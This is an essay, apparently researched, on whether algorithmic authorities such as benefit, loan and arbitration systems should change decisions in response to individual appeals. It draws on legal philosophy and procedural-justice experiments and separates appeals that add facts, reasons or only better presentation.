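# Should algorithmic authorities be movable by individual appeals and persuasion?

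## What does it mean for an automated authority to be movable?

Governments and companies use software to decide who receives a benefit, who gets a loan, which posts stay online and, more recently, who wins a contract dispute. An *algorithmic authority* is an automated system whose output settles, or in practice largely settles, what happens to a person. It is *movable* if what the affected person submits can change its decision in their case. Movability requires more than *voice*, which is the opportunity to state one's view to a decision-maker whether or not it changes the outcome. An agency that invites comments but files them unread gives people a kind of voice without being movable.

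In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) uses a wider notion that covers automated systems that give some people power over others by largely determining what those others can find out, what they can get and which choices they have. This includes search engines and recommendation feeds. The narrower term excludes them because they shape people's lives without making decisions about particular people that those people could appeal. Lazar also holds that it matters little whether a system counts as AI, because hand-written rules, simple regression and deep neural networks raise many of the same moral issues. That seems right for most purposes, but the technology matters a good deal for movability because it determines what a person can communicate to the system.

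The words "in practice largely settles" are there because software often doesn't make the decision itself. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making Better Practice Guide* (2025), official guidance for Australian agencies, lists systems that make a decision, systems that recommend one to an official, and systems that only summarise a file or gather facts for it. The same program can be an algorithmic authority in an office where officials sign whatever it recommends, and only an aid in one where they review the file themselves.

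### What each kind of system can take in

The oldest kind of automated authority is a fixed rule in software, such as a program that calculates a payment from a formula in legislation. It accepts only values for its fields, such as income, age and dates. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) gives a toy example for loans. An applicant who has a job and no career breaks counts as continuously employed, and only the continuously employed get the loan. If the record shows a break that never happened, the applicant can have the record corrected and the answer changes. Suppose instead that the break did happen, and the employer had encouraged it for training. That looks like a good objection, but the program has no field for it, so somebody would have to rewrite the rule to allow an exception.

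A statistical score works differently but has a similar limit. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) describe the mechanism in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. A lender cannot observe whether an applicant will repay, so it records a list of features *x* and uses a model to estimate the probability of repayment, *p(x)*. It approves the loan if *p(x)* exceeds a threshold *τ*, which it sets according to how much risk of error it will accept. An applicant can correct a wrong value in *x*, and the correction may raise the score above the threshold, but the model cannot use evidence outside the feature list. Freiesleben and colleagues compare this with a student whom a professor accuses of cheating. The student can produce drafts, handwritten notes and a version history, and the professor can take them into account. A detector built to score the submitted answers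 has no input for any of this, and the school has no second model that estimates guilt from the answers plus whatever the student brings, so the student has to find a person and explain why the drafts matter.

The newest kind is a *language model*, an AI system that is trained on text and can read and write language. It accepts anything a person can write down. The American Arbitration Association uses one in its *AI Arbitrator*, a service for two-party commercial and construction disputes that are decided on documents alone. The parties submit their claims, arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The model summarises these submissions, the parties check the summaries, and the model then analyses the key issues and drafts an award. The association stresses that a human arbitrator decides the case and edits and issues the award. The parties never see the model's analysis or its draft.

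Public bodies have begun to do something similar with people who did not opt in. Nevada's employment agency has been working with Google on a tool for unemployment benefit appeals. As The Nevada Independent reported, the tool reviews the material from an appeal hearing, checks it against state law and drafts a ruling that a human referee must sign off. In trials on old appeals, it sometimes cited the wrong law and missed documents, faults the agency says it has fixed. Accuracy problems delayed the project, but the agency was rolling it out by March 2026, according to *Nevada to use AI for unemployment appeals, some lawmakers skeptical* (2026), an Associated Press story in Arab Times. In Britain, the Home Office uses a model to summarise asylum cases for the officials who decide them. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published by the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group in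 October 2026, found that the department's experts had checked 0.3% of the summaries its tools generated between April and July. The summaries don't decide cases, but an official who relies on one won't see any argument it left out.

Of these systems, only the language model can itself be a party to an argument. People can override a rule or a score, and very often they should, but then it is the people who have listened. The software changes its output when a field changes. A language model takes in the argument as the same sort of material as the evidence, and its output can vary with both. (Nothing in this requires that the model understand the argument, only that the output depend on it.)

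An automated system could be open to argument without being a language model. Leofante and colleagues want machines that assess the grounds of a challenge and revise their own decision process when the challenge succeeds. They think the tools should come from computational argumentation, the branch of AI that formally represents arguments and the conflicts between them. But according to Freiesleben and colleagues, one earlier framework of this type needs a complete logical statement of the norms behind a decision and a ranking of the arguments by strength. In practice, few benefits agencies could supply either the statement or the ranking.

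### Fact, reason and presentation

A submission can move a decision in more than one way. Suppose an agency pays a mobility benefit to people who cannot walk 50 metres. A claimant writes on her form that she can walk about 60, but that she then has to spend the rest of the day in bed. The agency's automated system refuses her claim. She could appeal in three different ways.

In one appeal, she sends a medical report in which a specialist measured her walking distance at 30 metres. Her own estimate was wrong. This appeal supplies a missing fact or corrects a wrong one.

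In another, she accepts the 60-metre figure but argues that the legislators did not mean the rule for a case like hers. She says the distance test is meant to identify people who cannot get about, and that someone who can walk 60 metres only once a day is one of them. The form already contained every fact she relies on, and she adds a reason about how the rule applies or why she is due an exception.

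In the last case, she adds no facts or reasons. She, her nephew or a chatbot rewrites the original claim in clear, confident prose that uses the agency's vocabulary in the right places.

| What the appeal adds | Fixed rule | Statistical score | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical report | Grants the claim once someone enters the new distance | Changes if the report alters a recorded feature by enough to cross the threshold | Can weigh the whole report, including findings that fit no field |
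| Argument about the rule's purpose | No effect | No effect | Can change the decision |
| Better prose | No effect | No effect, unless the score uses the text itself | Can change the decision, though the case is the same |

The *merits* of a case are its facts and the rules and reasons that properly bear on it. The medical report and the argument about purpose both concern the merits. A *presentation effect* is a change in outcome caused by how a case is put, when its facts and reasons stay the same. If the better prose changes the result, that is a presentation effect.

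The argument about purpose can be a legitimate appeal, as the medical report can, at least against rules that a machine has learned from data. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (Cen and Raghavan, 2022) shows why. Learning methods and accuracy measures both rest on averages, so a rule can be excellent overall and wrong for a particular person. The person's type may be rare in the data, or the relevant information may be missing from the inputs. For example, a computer science department that admits graduate students on undergraduate major and grades alone will turn away good applicants who learned the subject at work. Cen and Raghavan add that people who invoke the right to be an exception need not prove that the rule erred in their case. They are asking the decision-maker to take care, in proportion to the possible harm, to rule out that they are exceptions.

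A reason can also be a bad one. The agency might answer that the legislators chose a distance because it is easy to measure, and that they knew some hard cases would fall on the wrong side. A movable authority must be able to respond to the argument, but it need not accept it. Whether it can grant the claim depends largely on whether the law left it any discretion. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide explains that policymakers use phrases such as "fit and proper person" to give agencies discretion to fit outcomes to individual circumstances. If the statute specifies only 50 metres, a language model that grants the claim because of the law's purpose may have exceeded its powers, even if the result is humane.

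These kinds of appeal can overlap. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) imagine Yaojun, a vegan, whom a hospital's model rates at high risk of chronic fatigue. The model's pattern makes sense, since vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a condition that tends to leave patients with too much iron. His diagnosis is a new fact, but it matters only together with a reason why the usual pattern fails for him. Better presentation can also correct an error, for example if the model overlooked the sentence about the claimant's afternoons in bed and the rewritten version puts it first. That presentation effect is welcome, though it would be better if the claimant had not needed the nephew's help.

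### Appeals, complaints and recourse

All three submissions in the example are *appeals*, which ask the agency to reconsider a decision and possibly replace it. A complaint to an *ombudsman*, an independent body that investigates complaints about an organisation, can address problems beyond a single decision. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Use of automated decision making by government consultation paper submission* describes the office's purpose as providing assurance that agencies treat people fairly and influencing "systemic improvement". The NSW Ombudsman, the state office that published *Automated decision making systems*, can investigate whether an agency has designed or used an automated system improperly. The claimant might therefore complain that the 50-metre test misses everyone with her condition, which could help many people but leave her own refusal in place. *Regulating for AI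 Legitimacy* (2026) combines the two routes for private companies, with a separate internal unit that hears the appeal, backed by an outside ombudsman, tribunal or regulator.

*Recourse* means changing one's circumstances to get a different result next time. Computer scientists have written far more about it than about appeals. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Barthe and colleagues, 2020) describes the task as giving both explanations and recommendations to people whom an automated system has treated unfavourably. A lender, for example, might advise an applicant to pay off a debt and apply again. Good advice improves the applicant's real prospects of repayment as well as the score. Recourse suits loans and job applications, but it suits disability claims very badly because the only recourse open to a claimant is for their condition to get worse.

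Writers don't agree on what "recourse" covers. *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse* (Alfano, 2023) uses the term for any guidance on the easiest way to get a decision reversed, whether by having a mistake in the file corrected or by making up for "existing shortcomings". Its main example is Robodebt, the Australian scheme that falsely accused nearly half a million people of welfare fraud. Those people had no shortcomings to address and needed someone to correct the record, which most recent writers would call contestability.

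### What contestability means

*Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues, 2025) offers the broadest of the recent definitions. It defines contestability as a property of an AI system that lets affected people challenge, scrutinise and influence either its immediate outcomes or its future decision-making. This includes audits, logs and lessons from patterns of complaint, as well as recourse.

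Freiesleben and colleagues narrow the idea to the reversal of individual decisions and treat it as the counterpart of recourse. Recourse is about what the person should change, assuming the decision is right, while contestability starts from the presumption that the decision may be wrong and calls for evidence. The paper names three kinds of evidence that ought to move a decision-maker by its own standards: incorrect feature values, overruling evidence from outside the feature list (like the student's drafts), and *predictive multiplicity*, where equally good models produce different decisions about the same person. Suppose a lender could have trained a hundred models from the same data by the same process, and 70 of them would reject an applicant whom the other 30 would approve. Whichever answer is right, a model drawn at random from that process has at least about a 30% chance of being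 wrong about this applicant. An appeal on that ground gives a reason to trust the score less without adding any fact about the applicant.

Huang and Grote consider only fully automated decisions. They define contestability as the provision of information that a person can use "as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked". They distinguish a triggering standard, which requires enough evidence to start a review, from an overturn standard, which requires enough to reverse the decision, and they adopt the first. On their view, a decision can be contestable even if the review upholds it.

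The deepest disagreement is about whether the institution shares the interests of the person appealing. Freiesleben and colleagues assume a lender that wants to find the people who will repay, so that a good appeal helps both parties, though they admit that many real settings are not like this. Huang and Grote treat the relationship as adversarial from the start, because an institution may prefer that nobody discovers its mistakes. The adversarial assumption seems safer for a benefits agency with a budget. But the person appealing also has an interest in the outcome, and none of these definitions does much to account for appeals that succeed when they should not.

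Moreira and colleagues propose a formula for how contestable a system is that includes the success rate of whichever stakeholder succeeds least often. This term is meant to promote equity, which is a good aim. But an authority that granted every appeal would score perfectly on it, and so would one that gave way to any sufficiently fluent letter, provided that everyone could obtain one. If only some people can, the result is *capture*, where outcomes depend on the skill or resources of the person arguing rather than on the merits. Capture can also result from differences in knowledge. Yaojun has to know some medicine to see which of his own facts matters, which is why Huang and Grote suggest case workers.

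Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a decision-maker that takes additional evidence into account makes, on average, no more wrong decisions than before, provided it gives all the evidence exactly its proper weight. A rule or a score is unaffected by how well an appeal is written because it doesn't take prose as input, but this also excludes any argument about the rule's purpose. A language model receives the medical report, the argument and the polish of the writing in a single stream of text. If it gives the polish any weight of its own, the theorem no longer applies, and the openness that lets a claimant correct a mistake can also let a weaker but better-written claim succeed.

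## Why should argument change a decision, and why should it not?

Judges had to work out how open to argument they should be long before anyone automated a benefits office, and lawyers and philosophers have made good arguments on both sides. Most of these writers had human judges in mind, and few separated the different things a submission can add. The distinction matters because an argument for or against giving weight to one of them, such as a claimant's medical report, may not apply to another, such as her nephew's prose.

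### Reasons to listen

The oldest reason to let argument change a decision is that a decision-maker who hears both sides is more likely to get the answer right. Lawyers call the principle *audi alteram partem*, "hear the other side". Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, note that modern lawyers usually treat a hearing as something owed to each party, while the principle's classical defenders also valued it as a way to find the truth. On either view, they argue, a party must have some chance of persuading the judge, so being allowed to speak is not enough.

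The search for truth gives the strongest support to appeals that supply facts, because the claimant knows things about her own legs that the agency doesn't. It also supports appeals that offer reasons, since an official who has applied the 50-metre test a thousand times may never have thought about someone who can walk 60 metres once a day. It gives much less support to appeals that rely on good prose, since an agency that reads carefully will find the same facts in a clumsy letter. This rationale values a hearing only as a means to the right answer, so it would give no reason to hold one if a system could reach that answer without hearing from anyone.

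In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, Fuller (1978) argues that a court differs from other impartial judges, such as a baseball umpire or a livestock judge at an agricultural fair, because it assures the affected party an opportunity to present proofs and reasoned arguments. The owner of a cow at the fair has no such assurance. Government employment doesn't explain the difference, since the livestock judge's duties would hardly change if the Department of Agriculture paid the judge's wages. Fuller infers from the opportunity to argue that there must be somebody to address, that this person must be impartial, and that the decision "must be prepared itself to meet the test of reason". An election doesn't have to meet that test because voters take part by voting, but when people can take part only by arguing, their participation is a farce unless the decision at least purports to be rational.

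Fuller's remark about rights works well as a test for appeals. Someone who says "Give me that!" may be begging or threatening, but someone who adds "I have a right to it" has to accept that there is some principle by which others can judge the claim. The medical report passes easily because it supplies a fact that falls under an existing principle, the 50-metre rule. The argument about purpose also appeals to a principle, though the agency may reject it. The polished letter adds no principle or relevant fact to the original form, so Fuller's account gives the agency no reason to answer it differently. Fuller does mention a litigant who appeals entirely to the emotions, but only while describing a view he rejects, that all that matters is having a judge and a chance to appear.

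The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron is the main source for a defence of hearings that doesn't depend on their producing better decisions. In *The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure*, he observes that a person, unlike a rabid animal or a dilapidated house, has a view about how a norm applies to their situation, and that to govern by law is to treat people as having such a view. He therefore holds that before a government imposes a serious loss on anyone, it owes them an impartial tribunal, a chance to present evidence and argue about what the law means for their case, and reasons that respond to their arguments. On this view, a secret committee that applied the right rules to people in their absence would wrong them even if it never made a mistake.

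Waldron's account of legal argument is the best support available for the argument about purpose. In his account, people who argue about the law claim that their reading makes more sense of the law as it stands, rather than simply lobbying for a better one. The other side replies that the law doesn't support that reading. The claimant makes this kind of argument when she says that the distance test exists to identify people who cannot get about. Waldron acknowledges that argument makes the law less certain, and that certainty is also a form of respect because it lets people plan their lives without asking an official first. He thinks the tension between the two is largely unavoidable.

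In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle explains why even a sound rule can need correcting. Legislators have to write in general terms, and on some matters no general statement is right in every case. He attributes the fault to the subject matter, not to the law or the legislator. *Equity* corrects the law in the unusual case by deciding as the legislator would have done if present. Aristotle compares it to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to follow the shape of the stone. Cen and Raghavan's right to be an exception closely resembles equity, but when a model has learned its generalisation from data, there is no legislator whose intentions could guide the correction, so somebody has to say what the model was for. An appeal to equity needs an unusual fact and a reason why that fact matters, and the style of the appeal is irrelevant.

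### Reasons to hold firm

Most objections to movability are objections to changing a decision because of how an appeal is presented. Some also apply to changing it because of the reasons given, and very few apply to changing it because of facts.

Aristotle's other comparison with a ruler supports the objectors. At the start of the *Rhetoric* he complains that handbooks on public speaking taught little except how to work on jurors' feelings. Moving a juror to anger, envy or pity, he says, is like bending a ruler before using it. Unlike the Lesbian ruler, which bends to fit the stone, this one is bent before it reaches any stone and will measure all of them wrongly. Aristotle objected to the presentation, not the facts, since he thought a litigant's proper business was to show whether the alleged thing had happened. He also thought that good laws should leave as little as possible to the people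 judging, who decide on the spot about neighbours they may like or hate.

Pity can be a response to something real. An account of a claimant's afternoons in bed may move the reader because the afternoons are bad, and Aristotle himself spends much of the second book of the Rhetoric explaining how anger and pity work. A feeling becomes a problem when it changes the outcome without reflecting anything relevant to the case. Whether or not a language model has feelings, the way a case is presented can distort its decision in the same way.

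Joseph Raz's objection is about finality. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he describes two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator. The arbitrator should decide based on the reasons that already apply to them, but the decision then replaces those reasons. If either party could still act on the reason they thought was better, there would be no point in having an arbitrator. This is Raz's *pre-emption thesis*, which holds that a legitimate authority's directive replaces some of the existing reasons rather than being weighed alongside them.

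The thesis counts against some arguments about purpose. If the legislators considered people who can walk a short distance once a day and chose 50 metres anyway, the claimant is asking the agency to reweigh what they already weighed. If nobody considered such people, it is much less clear that the rule has settled anything about them. The thesis mostly does not count against arguments about facts. Raz says the parties may ignore the arbitrator's decision if the arbitrator was bribed or drunk, or if important new evidence turns up.

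Raz's thesis has two further limits. It concerns how people should act under a decision, so someone who complies with a decision while appealing it is not defying the authority. It also applies only to legitimate authorities, which for Raz normally means that people follow the reasons that apply to them better by obeying than by judging for themselves. Some automated systems fall far short of this standard. In *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, a Psyche essay for general readers, the law professor Aziz Huq describes MiDAS, the system Michigan introduced in 2013 to handle unemployment claims. It flagged 40,195 claims as fraudulent over about two years, and roughly 85% of those flags were wrong. It is hard to see what reasons such a system could have pre-empted.

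Frederick Schauer's *Playing by the Rules* (1991) contains the most direct challenge to the argument about purpose. Suppose a restaurant bans dogs so that its customers can eat in peace. The rule keeps out a placid guide dog but not a customer who shouts. A waiter who admits every dog that seems quiet enough is applying the rule's purpose directly and treating the rule itself as advice. On Schauer's account, a rule functions as a rule only if people follow it even where it serves its purpose badly. Following it in those cases can make sense because the waiter will misjudge some dogs, and may make more mistakes than he would by applying the rule. Rules also let people predict decisions, and they keep power away from officials whose judgement others have reason to doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* makes this last concern central to the ideal that officials should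 act within established public norms and not on their own preferences.

This argument is serious against a claimant who can walk 60 metres. If the agency's language model may waive the distance test whenever it finds that the test does not serve its purpose, legislators have in effect handed control of the benefit to whoever configures the model. But the argument is much weaker for a pattern that a lender's model has learned from data. Usually nobody has published the pattern, applicants cannot plan around it, and the next round of training may change it. Without predictability, the argument rests mainly on the empirical claim that exceptions would cause more errors than they correct. Waldron would add that law contains standards such as "reasonable" as well as rules, and that the application of a standard is open to argument from the start. Schauer's defence of rules also allows factual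 corrections, since an agency that corrects a recorded distance from 60 metres to 30 and then grants the claim has followed its rule.

The last objection is about people who don't argue. A second claimant might have the same condition, the same 60 metres and the same refusal, but no nephew, and put the letter in a drawer instead of appealing. If the first claimant wins on the argument about purpose, the agency now has a principle that it ought to apply to both. If the first wins because a specialist measured her at 30 metres, the second may have a wrong figure on file too. The second claimant's grievance is that nobody checked, and refusing to correct the first claimant's record would do nothing for her. But if the first wins because of her prose, the agency gains nothing it could apply to anyone else, so presentation effects are unfair even when the person who benefits is in real need.

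Acting on a true fact can be unfair to people who are absent. Fuller discusses a will that left a collection of paintings to two museums in equal shares. The museum that gets the Renoir may care less about the Cézanne, so the paintings can't be argued over one at a time. He calls such problems *polycentric* and compares them to a spider web, where a pull on one strand changes the tension everywhere. He thought courts handled them badly, though he saw polycentricity as a matter of degree. A waiting list for public housing is polycentric because a medical report that moves one family up moves other families down, and they don't get a hearing.

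### Can a machine hear?

Fuller and Waldron both require a tribunal to attend to what people submit and respond to it. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, conclude from this kind of requirement that automated adjudication is an oxymoron to the extent that machines cannot respond to reasons. They cite tests in which inserting ungrammatical distractors into a passage cut some algorithms' accuracy from over 75% to 7%. Today's language models read far better than that, so the tests are no longer good evidence that machines cannot follow an argument. Chen and colleagues also raise John Searle's older objection that a computer can manipulate sentences without knowing what any of them mean, which no improvement in performance would answer.

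Fuller requires proofs and arguments to affect a decision because of what they prove and how well reasoned they are, and he requires the decision to withstand the same kind of scrutiny. A rule or a score cannot meet these requirements when the argument is about purpose, but a language model might. People can test whether a particular model does by changing an argument's reasons and style separately and seeing which affects the outcome. Fuller says that nobody condemns a voter who falls asleep during a political broadcast as they would a judge who sleeps through counsel's arguments. A model that misses a document, as Nevada's did in trials, fails in a similar way to the sleeping judge, but the agency has to answer for it.

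Waldron's requirement is harder to assess. If respect is something that only one mind can pay to another, then a system without a mind cannot pay it, however good its replies. But Waldron writes about law as a way of governing people, and a government might show respect by building a procedure in which submissions count and the reasons given really do answer them. On that reading it matters less who or what does the reading. The institutional version seems more plausible, given how little of anyone's mind a claimant gets in a busy office. It is still demanding. A language model can produce a courteous paragraph about an argument that had no influence on the result, and the claimant would have been answered without being heard. (Chen and colleagues found that people rated proceedings before an AI judge as fairer when there was a hearing, but feeling heard is not the same as being heard.)

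*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) considers four possible grounds for a right to have a human decide one's case: overall accuracy, the individual's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the quality of the state's reasoning, and wider social effects. Huq concludes that none of them justifies a general right, and proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. He also doesn't accept that dignity favours human decisions, because a rushed official who takes a dislike to someone may be harder to bear than an impersonal machine.

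The hardest case for this position is one Huq takes from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, who lost federal housing assistance as a result. The mistake came to light only because one official looked into it. Huq replies that people whom the system rightly refused will appeal too, and some will tell the reviewer false stories. The reviewer has no easy way to tell them from people like Taylor. Huq expects who appeals to depend more on wealth and education than on merit. He adds that human review often makes statistical predictions worse, a finding that goes back to the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954. When the US Supreme Court freed federal judges from binding sentencing guidelines in 2005, differences between judges grew sharply. If a system lacks important information, Huq would rather its designers added it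 for everyone than have officials supply it one appeal at a time.

These are good reasons to doubt a general right to a human decision, but much weaker reasons against movability, because they treat every submission alike. Huq says in a footnote that he will not separate offering evidence from making legal or moral claims, since in practice people mix them. The difference matters a great deal in Catherine Taylor's case, because she needed somebody to notice that an entry was false, not to exercise discretion or second-guess a prediction. Evidence that officials are bad at overriding risk scores, or that judges with more discretion disagree more, has little bearing on whether a reviewer can check a record. Huq also doubts that human reviewers will give new evidence its proper weight, as the theorem from Freiesleben and colleagues requires. That doubt is far more serious for arguments and sympathetic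 stories than for a document that anyone can verify. Even in Michigan, people working with MiDAS were wrong in about 44% of their fraud findings, as Huq reports in Psyche. He rightly calls this little better than a coin toss, but it is about half the error rate of the algorithm alone.

Coglianese, another legal scholar, is sympathetic to Huq. *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024), in The Regulatory Review, raises the possibility that the public will one day call for governments to use AI where it now prefers humans. Solove and Matsumi (2024) take the opposing view. They argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle and may never be, and that relying heavily on quantifiable data changes the kind of decision being made. Their point about morality applies to both credit scores and language models, though their point about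 numbers fits credit scores better.

The two sides agree on more than they seem to. Huq would also keep machines away from decisions that call for ethical judgement, and Solove and Matsumi agree that people often review algorithmic output badly. They disagree about how many decisions call for such judgement. Whether somebody can walk 50 metres can be measured, but deciding whether somebody "cannot get about" is closer to judging what a tolerable life requires. Legislators who replace the distance with the phrase would therefore admit the claimant's argument about purpose, but would also make it more doubtful that a machine should assess it.

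### Neither floppy nor stubborn

If both sides are partly right, a good decision-maker has to be both open to argument and firm. Amaya's *Reasoning in Character* (2025) approaches legal reasoning through the virtues of the person doing it, and gives weight to the particulars of a case and to the judge's perception and feeling. As Suttle and Lillis quote it, a good judge is willing to change position in response to others' arguments but avoids both "floppiness and fleetingness" and "rigidity and stubbornness". The judge also needs enough intellectual autonomy to form an independent view without being unduly influenced by the lawyers.

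Suttle and Lillis apply the same standard to language models. A judge is bad if no argument can persuade them, or if they agree with whoever spoke last. Judges should respond to the arguments but still make their own decisions.

It is hard to disagree that the right disposition lies between two vices, but this doesn't tell us where. An experienced judge may recognise the right place without being able to describe it, but a developer needs a target to train a model towards, and an agency that buys the model needs to know what to test. Suttle and Lillis decline to name a correct level of persuadability. They write that whether a model is too easily persuaded is "ultimately a political question", which depends especially on how a justice system should treat people who are less able to argue.

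The arguments on both sides support making an algorithmic authority more open to some kinds of appeal than to others. It should move readily when someone corrects a fact, as little as possible when someone only improves the prose, and as far as the law's discretion allows when someone offers reasons. This is close to what Amaya asks of a judge, but it focuses on what a decision-maker should yield to rather than how much it should yield. A single target level of persuadability would miss this difference, because a model could be a dreadful judge and still be moderately persuadable on average if it ignored half of all sound medical reports and gave way to half of all flattering letters.

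On a simple point of law, as Suttle and Lillis observe, one can check whether argument brought the decision-maker closer to the right answer. That question matters more on a hard point, where competent judges disagree and there is no agreed answer to check against. An advocate who wins may have found a better reason or put an ordinary one unusually well, and good advocates do both at once. Even a model unaffected by style would solve only part of the problem, because finding the reason is itself a skill. A claimant whose nephew thinks of the argument about purpose wins on the merits, while a claimant with the same merits but no such help loses unless the agency thinks of the argument for her.

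## Does being heard make people accept a machine's decision?

Apart from accuracy or respect, an agency has a practical reason to let claimants argue, which is that people who have had their say may accept a refusal they would otherwise resent. Psychologists have tested this idea with human decision-makers since the 1970s and, more recently, with automated ones. They usually measure how fair people think a procedure is. This is reasonable evidence about acceptance, since litigants who think a tribunal treated them fairly are more likely to recognise its authority. But a claimant who thinks a procedure is unfair may still put up with the result because she has no alternative.

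### Control over the process and control over the decision

In *Procedural Justice* (1975), the social psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker framed this research by distinguishing two kinds of control that a person can have in a dispute. *Process control* is control over which evidence and arguments reach the decision-maker, and *decision control* is control over the outcome. Neighbours who take a quarrel to a mediator keep decision control, because neither has to accept a settlement. If they go to an English or American court, they give decision control to the judge but keep much of the process control, because their lawyers choose the witnesses and arguments. In an inquisitorial system, where the judge leads the investigation, they give up much of both.

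The claimant who can walk 60 metres has no decision control in any appeal, because she cannot grant her own claim, however open the agency is to argument. She has some process control, because she decides whether to send the specialist's report and whether to argue about the purpose of the distance test. An authority is movable if her process control can affect the outcome.

Thibaut and Walker thought people wanted process control mainly because it gives them indirect influence over the decision. Someone who cannot dictate the verdict can still make sure the judge sees the best evidence. Psychologists call this the *instrumental* explanation, and it implies that a chance to speak is worth little to someone who knows it cannot affect the decision.

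The psychologists E. Allan Lind and Tom Tyler offered a rival explanation in *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988). They argued that people take the way an authority treats them as a sign of their standing in the group it represents. An official who listens to a claimant treats her as a member of the group whose view counts. On this account, being heard matters to people even when they have no hope of changing the result.

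Most people presumably want both the benefit and the respect, so both explanations can be partly true. The balance between them matters for algorithmic authorities. If people valued voice only for its influence, and could judge that influence accurately, an agency could ask claimants how fair its appeal system felt and learn from their answers whether it was movable. But if people also value voice as a sign of standing, the system might feel fair even if no appeal could change a decision.

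### Voice after the decision

Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley ran the best-known experiment on this question, published as *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990). They gave 179 students a scheduling task with the same final goal of 10 schedules, but varied whether and when the students could comment on the goal. For some students, the experimenter proposed 12 schedules, asked for their opinion and then settled on 10. For others, the experimenter set the goal at 10, made clear that it would not change, and then asked what they thought. The rest received the goal without being asked for their opinion.

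The students who spoke before the decision rated the procedure fairest, those who spoke afterwards rated it lower, and those who never spoke rated it lowest. Students who felt they had more control also tended to find the procedure fairer, as the instrumental explanation predicts. But differences in perceived control did not account for all of the increase in fairness ratings among students who spoke.

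The important comparison is between students who spoke afterwards and students who never spoke. Both groups had a goal of 10, and nothing either group said could have changed it, yet the students who had a chance to comment thought the procedure fairer. This is hard to explain by influence. The comparison between speaking before and speaking after is much harder to interpret, because students who spoke first also saw the goal fall from 12 to 10 and so had apparently won a concession. Their higher ratings may reflect the possibility of influence, pleasure at the concession, or both.

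A work goal in a laboratory is also a very mild imposition. Nobody lost a benefit, and the experimenter had no obvious reason to want the students to fail. Robert Folger, another social psychologist, had found in 1977 that voice could reduce people's sense of injustice even when it did not improve their outcome. But two years later, he and his colleagues reported that people who had a chance to speak, and then learned that their peers also thought the outcome unfair, could end up more dissatisfied than people who never had the chance. Psychologists call this the *frustration effect* and have come to associate it with procedures that look rigged, for example because the decision-maker gains by ruling against the speaker.

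In a 1987 study, Tyler found that letting people speak conveys respect only if they experience their participation as meaningful rather than as a sham. Derek Avery and Miguel Quiñones (2002) distinguished having an opportunity to speak from actually speaking, and found that speaking lowered people's judgement of the procedure's fairness when they saw little chance of influencing anything.

This need not contradict the scheduling experiment, because the students there had no reason to feel deceived. The experimenter told them the goal was fixed and asked for their views anyway. An agency that invites appeals but never grants one has broken a promise. People may well tolerate a hearing they know can't change the decision better than one that is supposed to change it but never does, although these experiments don't test that comparison directly.

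### A hearing before a machine

Chen and colleagues asked whether any of this carries over to automated judges. In September 2020 they showed each of 1,710 people, sampled to resemble the US population, a short story about a man who receives an unfavorable decision. Depending on the version, he wants a refund for a $2,500 camera with a smudged lens, asks for bail on a drugs charge, or awaits his sentence for manslaughter.

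The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided the case, and described both as highly competent. They also varied whether John had a hearing. If the algorithm was deciding, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words. They also varied whether the decision was *interpretable*, meaning that John or anyone else could trace the reasoning through a flowchart and see how a different fact would have changed the result.

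The participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. On average, they rated it 0.466 points lower when an algorithm decided. A hearing raised the rating by 0.297 points, and an interpretable decision by 0.305. None of these effects differed detectably between the camera and the prison sentence, which is surprising because the prison sentence had much higher stakes and involved much more moral judgement.

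A second study in March 2021 used only the bail story and 5,086 new participants. The results were similar, with a penalty of 0.578 points for the algorithm and gains of 0.287 for a hearing and 0.295 for interpretability. Together, the gains roughly cancel the penalty, so a machine that offers both would be rated about the same as a human who offers neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting". This is useful for courts that now decide minor cases without a hearing, but elsewhere the comparison favors the machine, because a human judge can hold a hearing too.

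Chen and colleagues also conclude that people find some meaning in a hearing before a machine. That seems right, though people may value it less than a hearing before a human. In the bail study, a hearing added about 0.36 points when the judge was human and 0.23 when the judge was an algorithm. In the earlier study, the figures were 0.47 and 0.13. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the hearing added less with an algorithm in both studies, and an experiment the size of the bail study could easily fail to detect a difference as small as the one observed there.

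To try to explain the penalty, the researchers also asked participants how often they thought the decision-maker was right, whether it had considered all the facts and understood John's perspective, and whether John felt he had a good opportunity to make his case. Perceived accuracy accounted for 29.3% of the penalty in the bail study, thoroughness for 27.3%, understanding for 12.0% and voice for only 2.0%. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, this analysis rests on a strong assumption that cannot be tested with the data. If it is roughly right, people rate machines lower more because they expect mistakes than because they think machines are bad listeners. Both studies also predate ChatGPT, and people who have since argued with a chatbot may imagine a hearing before a machine quite differently.

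The main limit is that participants judged a story about someone else. They did not lose the refund or go to prison themselves, and nobody asked whether they would obey the decision. Unlike the scheduling experiment, this design also cannot separate influence from standing. John's hearing came before the decision, and the story said it let the judge or algorithm assess his credibility and emotions. Participants may therefore have valued the hearing only because it provided more evidence.

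### When people judge the system that will judge them

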